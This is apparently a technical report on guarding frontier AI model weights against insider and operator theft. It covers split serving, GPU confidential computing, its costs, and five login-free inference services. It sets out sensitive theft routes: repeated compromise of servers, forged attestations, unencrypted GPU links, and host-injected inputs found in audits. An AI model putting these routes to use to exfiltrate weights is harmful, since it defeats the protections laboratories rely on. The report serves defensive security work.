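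If each serving group has eight servers that each hold an eighth of the weights, a fleet of 5,000 servers contains 625 groups. The thief doesn't have to take all eight parts from the same group, because every group holds the same eight parts. They can also collect the parts over several months, as long as the laboratory doesn't replace the model first.

If attacks on different servers were independent, splitting the model into eight parts would make theft of the whole model much less likely. With the same 0.01% chance per server, the thief would have about a 6% chance of getting any particular part during the year. The chance of getting all eight would be 0.06⁸, or roughly two in ten billion, compared with 39% for the unsplit model.

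However, that assumption is badly wrong for a determined thief. A technician who has compromised one server without anyone noticing can try the same thing again. If they know which server holds which part, they need eight successes. If the repair schedule sends them to servers at random, many visits will yield a part they already have, and the expected number of successes is:

8 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8) ≈ 22

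The realistic benefit is that the thief has to go undetected eight to 22 times, which gives cameras, tamper switches and colleagues many more chances to detect the theft. This helps, though a state that had recruited several technicians could finish sooner. A thief with seven of the eight parts might also be able to train a replacement for the last one, given enough computing power.

Splitting can also slow the model down, because the servers must exchange intermediate results for every piece of text it produces, and it adds cables that someone could tap. A similar weakness already exists between GPUs. According to *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, one of the company's protected modes leaves traffic between GPUs unencrypted and open to physical attack, although the equipment to read it may be hard to get. That traffic consists mostly of results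 computed from users' prompts, so the weakness is a greater risk to users' data than to weights.

If all eight servers receive the same decryption key, a thief who extracts it from one of them and has the encrypted file can decrypt the entire model, which removes the benefit of splitting it. Giving each part its own key fixes this only if the key service also limits which keys a machine can have. Otherwise, someone with one forged attestation could request all eight in turn. The laboratory should assign each listed machine to a single part and require a second person's approval for any reassignment. Replacing a failed server will then take longer, unless the laboratory keeps spares already assigned to each part.

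## What changes when the server is full of GPUs

As servers get bigger, a laboratory has less reason to split a model across several of them. Supermicro's *Secure AI* describes the HGX B300, a server with eight GPUs that have 288 gigabytes of memory each, or about 2.3 terabytes in all. The 8-bit version of Mistral Large 4 needs at least two servers with 80-gigabyte GPUs, but a single HGX B300 has room for two copies. Supermicro also offers the GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs that work as a single machine. With the same memory per GPU, it could hold 19 copies. Anyone who compromises one of these machines can get the whole model from it.

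A GPU has its own memory, firmware and control processor, so keeping administrators out of the main processor's memory doesn't protect the weights on a GPU unless the design covers the GPU as well.

### Where the weights go

Suppose a laboratory loads Mistral Large 4 into a virtual machine on one eight-GPU server. A program reads the model's weights from storage into the memory of the main processor (the CPU) and sends them over PCIe to the GPUs. Each GPU keeps about an eighth of the weights, or 131 gigabytes, in its own memory for as long as the server answers requests. While they work on a request, the GPUs exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct link between GPUs. If the model spans several servers, those results also cross a network. The weights cross these links less often, though a new server may copy them from one already running.

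According to NVIDIA, its newest rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, contains 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs and connects to other racks over InfiniBand or Ethernet. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* reports that each CPU has 1.5 terabytes of memory, which it shares with the GPUs over a version of NVLink. A single CPU's memory could therefore hold the entire file of model weights before any of it reaches a GPU.

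The table shows what a host administrator (someone with root on the host but no account in the virtual machine) could obtain at each point.

| Where the weights are | Ordinary server | Confidential virtual machine with GPUs in confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | The readable file, unless the laboratory encrypted it | Ciphertext, if the laboratory encrypted the file first |
| CPU memory | Readable weights | Ciphertext |
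| PCIe | Readable weights, from the memory where the GPU collects them | Ciphertext |
| GPU memory | Readable weights, if the administrator takes control of the GPU | Nothing, because the GPU blocks access |
| Links between GPUs | Readable data, through another GPU on the same links | Nothing through software, but some GPUs leave the wires unencrypted |
| Network between servers | Readable data, unless the laboratory's software encrypts it | The same |

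If Nitro works as AWS claims, its hosts are an exception to the middle column, because an ordinary GPU in one can hold readable weights that AWS's operators cannot get.

### How a GPU joins a protected virtual machine

GPU confidential computing extends a confidential virtual machine to cover the accelerators. For NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell generations, the server's CPU must support Intel TDX or AMD's equivalent, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*. The server then starts up as follows:

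1. Each GPU starts in confidential mode. A root of trust inside the chip checks that NVIDIA signed the firmware, and the hardware blocks any change to it until the next reset.
2. The GPU closes off an area of its memory called the compute protected region. Hardware firewalls keep the host out. The GPU itself can work on readable weights inside the region at full speed.
3. The GPU and the driver in the virtual machine agree on keys, which will encrypt the data and commands that pass between them.
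4. The CPU signs a measurement of the virtual machine. The GPU signs a report on its own state with a private key that went into the chip at manufacture and that no software can read.
5. A program in the virtual machine sends both pieces of evidence to a key service, which has them checked against approved values. It may pass the GPU's part on to a verification service that NVIDIA runs.
6. If both parts pass, the key service releases the decryption key to the virtual machine.
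7. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its protected memory and encrypts them again for the GPU. It puts the ciphertext in a bounce buffer, an area of memory that the host can see. The GPU collects the ciphertext and decrypts it inside the protected region.

Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes the same path for the weights, and NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* sets out the exchange with the key service.

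The key service has to check the CPU and the GPU together. If it checked only the CPU, a host administrator could attach a GPU with confidential mode switched off and read the weights from it. If it checked only the GPU, the administrator could attach a genuine GPU to a virtual machine they controlled. TEE.fail defeated the joint check in much this way, with a forged Intel attestation and a real GPU in another computer.

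Attestation normally happens once, at start-up, so it adds no delay to individual requests, as NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* points out. But a restarting server depends on NVIDIA's verification service as well as the key service, unless the laboratory can check the GPU's evidence itself.

The bounce buffer is a workaround for hardware that can't let a GPU read a virtual machine's encrypted memory directly. Two newer standards, TDISP and IDE, allow direct access over an encrypted link. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that both the CPU and the GPU must support them, and that any PCIe switch in between must pass the encrypted traffic through. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested a Blackwell server with recent Intel processors that was still using bounce buffers.

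### What Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin cover

A Hopper GPU, such as the H100, can join a confidential virtual machine on its own. For larger models, NVIDIA added a mode called Protected PCIe, which assigns eight GPUs and the four switches between them to one virtual machine. NVIDIA says attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs. Traffic between the GPUs is unencrypted, so the protection depends on no other virtual machine having access to those links and on nobody tapping the wires. According to NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes*, this mode works only on one design of air-cooled server and supports only NCCL, NVIDIA's library for moving data between GPUs. A laboratory with a faster library of its own couldn't use it in this mode.

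Blackwell GPUs can encrypt NVLink traffic, and NVIDIA gives a limit of eight GPUs for its HGX B200 and B300 servers. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* also requires every GPU on the host to go to the same virtual machine, which would suit a laboratory that fills whole servers with one model. The encryption arrived later than the hardware. A user on NVIDIA's forum found that the links didn't appear when all eight GPUs were in a confidential virtual machine, and got them working with a later driver (*How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*). Corvex (2026), a cloud company, said in March that it had the encrypted links in production, but that is the company's own account.

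It's less clear what the 72-GPU Blackwell racks protect. On a page that covers the GB300 NVL72, Supermicro advertises support for confidential virtual machines. But that rack uses NVIDIA's Grace CPUs, and Nertney and Mandakolathur list only Intel's and AMD's technologies as suitable. A laboratory should get a clear written answer from NVIDIA before relying on confidential mode in these racks.

For Vera Rubin, NVIDIA claims much wider coverage. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the NVL72 as a single security domain that includes all 72 GPUs, all 36 CPUs and the links among them. That would cover all of a very large model, as long as it fits in one rack. But NVIDIA also makes the CPUs, so the laboratory would depend on one company for both the CPU and GPU attestation, whereas Intel or AMD supplies the CPU part on an HGX server. Apple requires two roots of trust from independent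 vendors on Google's hardware, which would presumably rule out an NVIDIA-only check.

The protection does not extend to the ordinary network between machines in any GPU generation. NVIDIA's guidance for confidential containers says that applications must set up their own secure channels and use suitable storage. This affects any laboratory that spreads one copy of a model over several racks. It also affects laboratories that process prompts on one group of servers and generate answers on another, because users' data has to pass between the two groups.

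In October 2026, NVIDIA added an option called Confidential Bare Metal for developers of frontier models who rent dedicated servers from other companies, according to 新浪网's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). The developer runs and verifies the whole machine, and NVIDIA says that the infrastructure provider stays outside the trusted boundary. That could help against a cloud provider's operators. It also makes the developer's own engineers the host's administrators, and NVIDIA's short description includes no promise to keep them out. To do that, the developer would still need an image without logins and a key policy that its engineers couldn't change alone.

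### Google's TPUs and AWS's Trainium

For accelerators without a confidential mode, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either giving only the CPU's protected environment access to the accelerator, or treating the whole virtual machine, including the accelerator, as the protected environment. Data then crosses the link to the accelerator unencrypted, and they warn that the approach isn't airtight. The accelerator also needs its debugging features switched off, because a memory dump or a performance counter could bypass the protection.

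They also describe a stronger option, in which only the accelerator can obtain the key and the CPU just passes ciphertext along, so nothing on the CPU would ever hold readable weights. NVIDIA's scheme doesn't go that far, because the virtual machine decrypts the weights before sending them to the GPU.

Instances with Trainium, AWS's own AI chip, run on Nitro hosts like the company's other recent instance types, so AWS's claim to exclude its operators should apply there too. That claim covers access by people and software, but it doesn't establish that the chips encrypt their memory or the links between them. A laboratory would therefore be relying on AWS's physical security to stop anyone from tapping the wires.

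Google's equivalent, the TPU, does not yet support confidential computing, according to elsiejang1's blog post *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. Google could still restrict its own operators by other means, as AWS does. elsiejang1 also argues that security depends on the least secure chip and data centre a laboratory uses. If a laboratory runs the same model on NVIDIA GPUs, TPUs and Trainium, a thief needs to get into only one of the three fleets.

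### What the protection costs

Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, ran models on one server with eight B200 GPUs, with the protection on and then off. They assumed the protection was secure and measured only speed. The GPUs did arithmetic almost as fast with the protection on, but the encryption slowed communication in several ways.

Loading slowed the most. In one test, the speed of copying from CPU to GPU fell from 51.6 gigabytes per second to 3.5, though another test reached about 10. A single CPU core does the encryption for each GPU, so adding threads doesn't help. At the slowest of these speeds, loading 131 gigabytes onto each of eight GPUs at once takes about 38 seconds instead of 2.5. This hardly matters if the server then keeps the model loaded for days, but it matters much more if the server keeps switching models. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez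 Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested such switching on a single H100 and found that throughput was 45–70% higher without the protection, which means the protection reduced throughput by 31–41%.

Commands are slower too. A model writes its answer in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and each step of the process produces one token for every request in the batch. During a step, the CPU sends the GPU many small jobs. Encryption adds about 12 microseconds to each:

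added time per step ≈ number of jobs submitted × 12 µs

With the small model Qwen3.5-9B and eight requests at a time, the serving software submitted about 185 jobs per step. That adds roughly 2.2 milliseconds to a step that otherwise takes 4.5. Recording the jobs in advance, in what NVIDIA calls a CUDA graph, reduces this delay because the CPU can submit many of them together. In a synthetic test with 181 jobs per step, protected steps took 2.41 times as long as unprotected ones when the CPU sent each job separately, and 1.04 times as long when it sent a single recording.

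NVLink encryption reduces bandwidth between GPUs by 10–18%, and small writes take about four times as long. This slows the service most when prompts are long and answers are short, because the GPUs exchange a lot of data while they process a prompt. The slowdown also depends on how the laboratory divides the model. In one test, splitting each layer's attention calculation between GPUs made the slowdown grow from 9% to 14.5% as prompts lengthened from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. For a different model with no such split, it fell from 11% to 2%.

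*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports tests of one H100 on Google Cloud. Users waited 22–28% longer for the first token, in addition to the lost throughput. All loss figures below are relative to unprotected throughput.

| Source | GPUs | Model and load | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | 1 H100 | Several models, swapped in and out, in batches | 31–41% |
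| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests per second | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests per second | 17% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen3.5-9B, batch of 8 | 33% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen3-8B, 64 requests at once, unmodified software | 39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, up to 32 requests at once, patched software | Under 1% |
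| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), 32 requests at once, answers of 2,048 tokens | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | The same model and number of requests, answers of 256 tokens | 14% |

Software explains much of the spread in the results. In the 39% case, the GPU sat idle after every step while the CPU collected the new tokens. A patch moved that copying into the background, which almost eliminated the loss on a single GPU. Wang and colleagues did no detailed profiling, so it's hard to say whether similar changes would have helped on their H100. They also had secure boot switched off, so their machine wasn't fully locked down. NVIDIA's claim of "up to 98%" of normal performance agrees with the best results in the table, but it is a maximum, and typical performance may be lower.

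A laboratory that needs the output of 5,000 unprotected servers would have to add about 155 more if protection reduced each server's output by 3%, but more than 1,000 if it reduced output by 17%.

### Broken GPUs and changing software

GPUs also break often, which gives people regular reasons to want access to the servers. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 H100s, or roughly one every three hours. GPU problems, including faults in GPU memory, caused 58.7% of them, which comes to one GPU fault per 86,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, an eight-GPU server would have a fault about every 15 months, and a fleet of 5,000 such servers would have 11 a day.

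Inference may well differ, since it loads the GPUs less evenly and newer hardware has its own weaknesses. Meta's staff had to intervene significantly by hand only three times, and automation dealt with the other interruptions, which is encouraging for a fleet without logins. However, broken hardware still needs replacing. If one in three of those faults required a technician to open the server, the fleet of 5,000 would need about 1,350 such visits a year, each an opportunity for a physical attack.

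Automation can decide most cases from a short list of measurements: temperature, power draw, utilisation, memory errors, link errors and the driver's fault codes. These can leave the server in a fixed format, as on Apple's nodes, because none needs to contain weights or prompts. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential Compute*, the company introduced Fleet Intelligence, a service for monitoring GPU fleets, in May 2026. NVIDIA also says that Rubin hardware can test itself without downtime.

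Asad and Grunseid found two faults that such measurements would reveal. In the first, earlier programs sometimes left a protected GPU in a bad state, in which it reported 100% utilisation and drew more power but got less done. Restarting the machine fixed it. Before they understood this, they measured a 16% loss on a workload that really lost 2%. In the second, the GPU was waiting for the CPU, so throughput, utilisation and power all fell together.

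Asad and Grunseid had to switch the GPU into debug mode to time individual jobs and find out exactly why it was waiting. Confidential mode disables GPU tracing in NVIDIA's profiler and restricts precise timers, since both could leak protected data. A laboratory should keep profilers on its test servers, leave them out of its production images, and have the key service refuse any GPU in debug mode.

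Some hardware faults are harder to diagnose with fixed measurements. A damaged GPU may occasionally return a wrong number without reporting an error, so none of the measurements change. The laboratory can catch some of these GPUs by regularly giving each one a calculation with a known answer, but a fault that appears only at a certain temperature or with certain data may go undetected. An intermittent link fault can look like a hang in NCCL, and a specialist may need to compare several machines to tell them apart. If the GPU's firmware crashes, NVIDIA may be the only company able to interpret the crash dump, which could contain part of the model. The laboratory should therefore try to reproduce the crash with stand-in weights before sending anything to NVIDIA.

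The software is a harder problem than the hardware. The driver, NCCL and the serving framework run inside the protected virtual machine and can access unencrypted weights, so they belong to the trusted computing base, the set of components that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. They are large and change quickly. Encrypted links on the B200 needed a new driver, and the best results in the table came from a special branch of the serving software. Each update also needs new approval in the key policy.

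This conflicts with Pattern Labs and Anthropic's advice to keep the trusted program small and change it rarely. Anthropic's "virtual accelerator" helps by moving the main inference server outside the protected machine, but the software that drives the accelerator presumably has to stay inside. A laboratory could freeze those components for months at a time and accept only security fixes, but its models would then run more slowly than those of a competitor that installs every improvement.

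## Large-model services that already run without operator logins

Amazon, Apple, Cohere, Google and Meta all run AI services in which, they say, their staff cannot access users' data. The models include Claude and Gemini. If the companies are right, a company can serve frontier models to the public without giving its operators a way to read the prompts. But none of the five clearly makes the same promise about the model weights.

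### Amazon Bedrock's Mantle engine

Amazon Bedrock is an AWS service that lets customers use AI models from several companies. The customer sends a prompt, and AWS runs the model in Bedrock's own account. Nitro alone doesn't keep out the administrators of the account that rents an instance, and on Bedrock those administrators also work for AWS.

AWS designed Mantle, the engine that runs Bedrock's models, without operator logins. Nobody at AWS can sign in to Mantle's servers or read customers' data on them, according to AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, which Liguori, Mantle's lead engineer, wrote in December 2025. AWS left out SSH, serial consoles and Session Manager, its own tool for opening remote sessions. Operators maintain the system through automation and administrative APIs, and AWS can deploy new inference software only if it has a valid signature.

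AWS also says that it uses NitroTPM attestation for the services that handle model weights and process prompts. Attestation would protect the weights most if a key service checked the measurements before releasing the decryption key. AWS doesn't say whether one does, or whether a model's owner can check the measurements independently.

An August 2026 version of AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* states that all Bedrock models run on Mantle, whichever of the service's two addresses a customer uses. It mentions Anthropic's Claude models but doesn't specify which versions.

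AWS promises that no operator from AWS, the customer or the model's owner can read customers' data, including prompts and replies. The owner's staff have no access to the Bedrock account. This arrangement would be good for weights too, because neither company's staff could open a session on a server that holds them. Wilson lists the exposure of weights to operators among the problems AI poses for confidential computing, so AWS is evidently aware of it. However, AWS makes no explicit promise about weights on Mantle, and it does not describe how the weights reach the servers, where it keeps the stored copy or who controls the key. The Nitro clause in AWS's contract may not cover the weights either, because it protects a customer's content and these instances belong to AWS.

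AWS names no outside reviewer of Mantle. The only outside review on Wilson's slides is NCC Group's 2023 review of Nitro, done more than two years before AWS described Mantle's design. A July 2026 version of AWS's general page on operator access gives KMS, EC2, Lambda, EKS and Wickr as examples of services with zero operator access. Bedrock isn't among them, but AWS doesn't present the list as complete.

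### Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud

Apple owned everything in the original version of Private Cloud Compute (PCC), from the chips to the software. In the version it announced in June 2026, the models run on Google's machines in Google's data centres. Apple uses this version for its most demanding features, such as complex reasoning and tasks in which the model operates other software. NVIDIA describes the models as Apple Foundation Models that Apple and Google built with the technology behind Gemini.

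The servers use Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode, and Google's Titan security chip as a root of trust. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) add in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Apple and Google developed an open-source version of the host's software so that outsiders can inspect it.

Apple doesn't rely on confidential computing alone. It points out that privileged access to the host can still help an attacker through side channels, which are indirect clues such as how long an operation takes. Apple therefore counts the host's firmware and operating system as part of the trusted computing base and bans privileged access to them as well. To read a prompt, a Google operator would have to find a way into a host that has no logins and then get past TDX.

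These two barriers should also make it harder for Google's operators to copy the weights, but Apple's other measures suit users' data better:

- Apple's rule of two independent roots of trust covers components that could leak users' data. Apple doesn't state a similar rule for components that could leak weights.
- The inference software that users share runs for only a short time before the system replaces it. This clears away traces of earlier requests, but the new copy needs the same weights.
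- A separate confidential virtual machine, which receives no outside input, holds the attested keys. Someone who took over the inference software with a malformed prompt wouldn't get those keys, but would probably be able to read the weights.

Apple's devices also trust only PCC software that Apple has approved, so they would reject any version Google substituted. Apple's release staff could still approve a harmful version, although Apple promises to publish every program for inspection.

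Apple planned to phase in these protections over the summer, which has now ended, but it is unclear whether all of them are in force. Apple also promised an update to its Security Guide and details of a research programme later in 2026. Through its bounty programme, researchers are to get access to live nodes in a research mode. This would let them test the real hardware, which they can't do with a virtual machine on a Mac. To keep its production weights secret, Apple will have to keep them off those nodes or prevent researchers from copying them.

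### Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted

Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, offers a hosting service called Model Vault Encrypted. Each customer's model runs on dedicated servers, in a confidential virtual machine with an NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode. According to Cohere's *Security Model*, neither the cloud provider nor the staff who manage the Kubernetes cluster can read prompts or responses, and neither can Cohere's own operators and support staff.

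The customer's software checks this before it sends anything. It gets the server's attestation, which Intel's checking service, Intel Trust Authority, has compared with the expected measurements. If the measurements don't match, the software doesn't connect. Otherwise, it encrypts the prompt with a key that the protected environment generated, so the load balancer handles only ciphertext.

Cohere says that the virtual machine's image comes from an open-source pipeline with reproducible builds. If so, a customer could rebuild the image and compare the hashes, which neither Apple nor Meta seems to make possible. Some firmware from the hardware vendors and the cloud platform remains closed-source, and Cohere acknowledges that customers have to trust it.

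Cohere is less convincing on physical attacks. It lists them as a remaining risk, but its examples are power analysis and invasive chip probing, not the cheap memory-bus attacks of 2025. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* claims that memory dumps yield "nothing useful" because data outside the processor is always encrypted, but TEE.fail contradicts this. Cohere also doesn't mention having a list of approved machines like Apple's hardware ledger.

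Cohere's promise covers only prompts and responses. The same hardware should also hide weights in the GPU's memory from the cloud provider. Cohere notes in the primer that weights pass through that memory, but doesn't say who can access the stored copy or its key. In describing the design, Cohere doesn't mention specific models or an outside audit.

### Google's Private AI Compute

Google introduced Private AI Compute in November 2025 for features on its phones that need Gemini models too large to run on a phone. The models run on what Google calls a hardened TPU platform, which it claims offers protection comparable to confidential computing. The other steps run on ordinary processors in confidential virtual machines.

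Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) says that nobody can open a shell on the service's nodes, and that nobody can reach users' data even in a break-glass emergency. Elsewhere at Google, a few teams can still open a shell on production machines.

Google hired NCC Group to review the system. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) describes 100 person-days of work by ten consultants, who reviewed the architecture and some of the source code and settings, but not the confidential computing platform that the ordinary processors use.

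Google's rules for administrators are a good example of how to allow repairs without allowing access to data. Google applies a broad set of permissions while a server is being prepared or repaired, and a stricter set once the service is running. According to Google, staff can return to the broad permissions only by reinstalling the server. If reinstalling erases everything on the server, technicians have wide powers only while it is empty and can do almost nothing once it is running. The consultants found both sets of rules appropriate, but they didn't check how Google had implemented them.

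The consultants also considered crash dumps, which could contain weights as well as prompts. Over a shared screen, Google deliberately crashed each of the three programs that handle readable user data, and no dump appeared. The consultants found that developers could still see the programs' error messages, but Google replied that it removes any text from them that isn't fixed in the source code. The program that runs the model also had two settings for remote crash collection, which Google says gathers only metadata. The consultants had to rely on Google's tools and explanations for much of this.

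The network rules seem to protect weights less well. Google's programs may contact a large number of other internal services, and the consultants briefly checked more than 370 of these connections. Google acknowledges that the rules reduce accidents but wouldn't stop a malicious program, because it could ignore them. A dishonest engineer who got such a program approved would have many places to send the weights. The management software on a Nitro host, in contrast, opens no outgoing connections.

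Anderson and colleagues reported 11 findings: three medium risk, four low risk and four informational. Two of the medium-risk findings could let an attacker exhaust a server's resources. The third concerned timing clues that might reveal which user had sent a request. Google said it was working on the findings. The consultants recommended dynamic testing, which probes a running system, to confirm that the controls work as designed.

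Users also have to trust Google. A phone relies on a key held by Google's key service instead of checking the server that runs the model. The key service relies on Borg Prime, Google's central controller, to check the first server that receives the prompt, and Borg Prime also checks the later servers. Google could read the prompts if it approved a modified server. It publishes hashes of the programs it runs, but at the time of the review, auditors needed access to its internal systems to confirm which programs the hashes referred to.

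This weakness matters much less for weights, because Google owns Gemini and needs protection from individual employees and intruders rather than from itself. Anderson and colleagues judged the protection against malicious insiders to be high, but their assessment and Google's promise both concern users' data rather than weights. Google also runs Gemini for its ordinary products, where an insider might find the same weights less well protected.

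### Meta's Private Processing

Meta built Private Processing to offer AI features in WhatsApp, with early ones including message summaries, without being able to read people's messages. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) requires that no other system, including Meta's own, can access users' data during processing. In May 2026, Meta added Incognito Chat for private conversations with its AI assistant. MacRumors' *Meta AI App Gets 'Incognito Chat' as OpenAI Faces Lawsuits* (2026) reports Mark Zuckerberg's claim that Meta can't access the environment where the model runs. Apfelpatient, a German technology site, identifies the model as Muse Spark, which Meta released in April. On 19 August, Meta was still describing the feature as rolling out, according to TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat*.

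The models run on NVIDIA H100 GPUs attached to AMD confidential virtual machines. A user's phone checks the attestation of the first virtual machine and looks for a signature from Cloudflare, an outside company, showing that the machine's image is in a public transparency log. The first machine then checks the ones behind it.

Trail of Bits tested WhatsApp's Private Processing system in February 2025, before its launch. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) lists Meta's engineers among the possible attackers because they have administrative access to the hosts and physical access to the data centres. Meta had proposed extra protection for the hosts, but Trail of Bits didn't review it. The confidential virtual machine was therefore the main barrier between a user's message and a Meta operator with root access to the host.

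Six consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on the review, with the source code and running machines available to them. They reported 28 findings and rated eight as high severity. Several would have let an operator get past that barrier:

- **Environment variables.** These are settings that a program reads when it starts. The host could pass harmful ones into the virtual machine and take control of it. Meta now accepts only a fixed set and checks their contents.
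- **Hardware descriptions.** The host gives the virtual machine tables that describe its hardware, and these can include instructions for the operating system to run. A malicious host could add its own. Meta's start-up software now compares the tables with an approved hash.
- **GPU attestation.** The software didn't check the GPU's attestation, so an operator might have attached a GPU without protection. Meta added the check.

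None of these attacks needed a shell in the approved image. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) concludes that any input attestation doesn't cover can become a vulnerability.

By the final report in August 2025, Meta had resolved 16 findings, partly resolved four and left eight open, all of low severity or informational. It had fully resolved six of the high-severity findings, but only partly resolved one about tying attestations to its own machines. Meta now registers each machine when it first appears and publishes a hash of each processor's certificate, but this doesn't prove that nobody had tampered with the processor beforehand. The other partly resolved high-severity finding is that outsiders can't fully reproduce Meta's images. Trail of Bits' later statement that Meta had patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised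 WhatsApp's privacy model therefore seems slightly overstated.

NCC Group separately reviewed the message-summary feature. CyberInsider's *WhatsApp's AI system passes security audit but with asterisks* reports that the review took 115 person-days, and heise online's *Writing Help* reports 21 findings. Both reviews came out in August 2025, about nine months before Incognito Chat, so they don't show how well Meta has protected the newer feature.

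Private Processing is the best example of how protecting users' data can differ from protecting weights. Meta puts a hash of the model files in the transparency log so that nobody can swap the model unnoticed. The hash is of little use unless somebody examines the files, so Meta shares the weights with outside reviewers under non-disclosure agreements. That is reasonable for users, but it means more people could leak the weights. Hess and colleagues also list read and write access to models among the powers of Meta's engineers and contractors. At least some of them could presumably copy the weights without touching the protected servers.

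Two of Meta's fixes would still help protect weights. Approved images now expire after three weeks, which limits how long an attacker can use an old one with a known flaw. Meta also stopped loading models from the risky pickle format.

### The five services compared

Understandably, the companies promise little about weights. Users want to know who can read their prompts, but a company has no similar need to tell the public how it guards its models against its own staff. The table records only the companies' public promises and the evidence for them, and they may have protections for weights that they haven't described.

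| Service | Models | Whose staff can't read users' data, by the company's account | What the attestation covers, and who checks it | Outside evidence | Does the promise cover weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mantle | All Bedrock models, including Claude | AWS and the model's owner | Services that handle weights and prompts. AWS doesn't say who checks. | AWS names no review of Mantle. NCC reviewed Nitro's design in 2023. | Not explicitly, though attestation covers the services that handle them |
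| PCC on Google Cloud | Apple Foundation Models for demanding tasks | Apple and Google | Software from the firmware upwards. The user's device checks that Apple approved it. | Apple has promised to publish the software and give researchers access to live nodes. | No |
| Model Vault Encrypted | Cohere doesn't name them | Cohere and the cloud provider | The virtual machine and the GPU. The customer's software checks through Intel's service. | Cohere names no audit. | No |
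| Private AI Compute | Gemini | Google | Servers and their software. Google's internal services check. | Anderson and colleagues report 11 findings from a review of the design, code and settings. | No |
| Private Processing | Muse Spark for Incognito Chat, according to Apfelpatient | Meta | Virtual machines, GPUs and hashes of the model files. The phone checks the first machine, which checks the others. | Hess and colleagues report 28 findings, partly from tests on running machines. NCC's separate review produced 21. | No. Outside reviewers can see the weights under non-disclosure agreements. |

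## Could frontier laboratories protect their weights this way?

A frontier laboratory is a company that develops the most capable AI models. The argument for taking operator logins off its inference fleet has five premises:

1. A server that answers requests has readable weights in its memory.
2. If the laboratory's operators can open a session on that server, one of them, or a thief with a stolen account, can copy the weights.
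3. Removing those sessions closes this route at every site where the weights are readable.
4. The routes that remain are fewer and easier to watch.
5. The laboratory can still run the fleet at an acceptable cost.

The claim about memory is hard to dispute, since nobody can yet run a large model at a useful speed on encrypted weights. The other four claims need closer examination.

### What a login exposes

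Anthropic comes close to conceding that logins expose the weights. In its *Risk Report: February 2026*, the company says that its protections aim to stop criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies from stealing the weights of its most capable models, but that "sophisticated insiders" are out of scope. A footnote defines these as any insiders who have persistent access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. That would include an engineer of ordinary skill whose job involved logging in to inference servers. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by rud.is on the company's next report, sophisticated insiders were still out of scope in August.

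Anthropic requires a second employee to approve access to weights, so a thief with one stolen account may not be able to reach them. But if approval gives an engineer a root shell, the engineer can read the weights like any other administrator. The premise therefore holds in a slightly weaker form where a company requires approval.

Removing logins protects the weights from copying but doesn't stop people from misusing the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a few contractors who exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. For about two weeks, the key also worked for Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Nobody took the weights, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, which it could not have done if someone had stolen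 a copy.

### Every place where the weights are readable

The premise about every site is the hardest to satisfy. Anthropic's February report lists four places where customers could use Claude Opus 4.6: Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, and Anthropic's own service. The forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a laboratory's weights are no more secure than its compute providers, and that Anthropic is probably not safe from corporate spies who work at those companies.

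The objection is right about the weakest site, but it doesn't justify keeping logins at the others. A laboratory can run its most valuable model only at sites that meet its standard and offer older models elsewhere. Different chips are less of an obstacle than they seem, because a server image without a shell doesn't depend on any feature of the accelerator. Confidential computing modes do depend on the accelerator, so physical protection would still vary from site to site.

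The laboratory would have to choose which models to protect based on their weights, not their product names. According to rud.is, Anthropic's restricted model Mythos 5 and its generally available model Fable 5 have identical weights, but Fable 5 has broader filters. A thief who copied Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5's too, without the filters.

Researchers' copies are a bigger problem, because researchers change their code constantly and often need a shell. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions that the company ran frontier models in its research clusters. In *Security*, a 2025 talk, the speaker said that some weights were still on researchers' own machines, including laptops, although laboratories would probably move them into data centres.

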